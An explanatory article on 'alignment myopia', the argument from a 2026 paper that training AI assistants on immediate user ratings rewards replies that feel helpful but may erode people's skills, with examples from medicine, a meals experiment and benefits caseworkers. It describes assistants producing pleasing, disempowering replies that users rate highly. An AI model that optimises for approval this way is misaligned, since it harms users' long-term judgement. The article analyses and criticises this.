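Companies train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of replies and choices between them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes people's current preferences are a good guide to what will benefit them later. The paper calls the narrow focus on immediate preferences *alignment myopia*. A reply that saves effort and makes someone feel capable will often get a good rating, but the rating is little evidence of whether their ability to judge will be better or worse next year. The paper cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI at first but gradually lost expertise.

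Participants in the meals experiment gave their lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following wrong advice. A developer choosing on ratings alone would have dropped the most effective designs. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that users often rated potentially disempowering conversations highly.

Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, review existing research and argue for training that takes long-term effects into account. They don't test whether training on ratings causes people to lose skills, and they say that model behaviour is only one cause of the harms they describe. Developers also have some reason to offer tools that make people think. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell assistants with learning modes that ask guiding questions. But a student who finds the questions tiresome can usually switch to the ordinary assistant and ask for the answer.

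Training an assistant on its long-term effects would be difficult. A developer can collect a rating within seconds, but it would have to follow a caseworker's work closely for months to find out whether she had become better at assessing households. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much of the change was due to the assistant rather than her colleagues or a new manager.

The benefits agency's incentives may be no better than the developer's. If it chooses software by how many files a caseworker can close in a day, a supplier that adds a two-minute question about the household will lose to one that doesn't. The agency could instead require suppliers to test their products with real caseworkers, planted errors and a realistic time limit, and publish the results before it signs a contract. It would probably pay more per file, and some applicants would wait longer for their rent.
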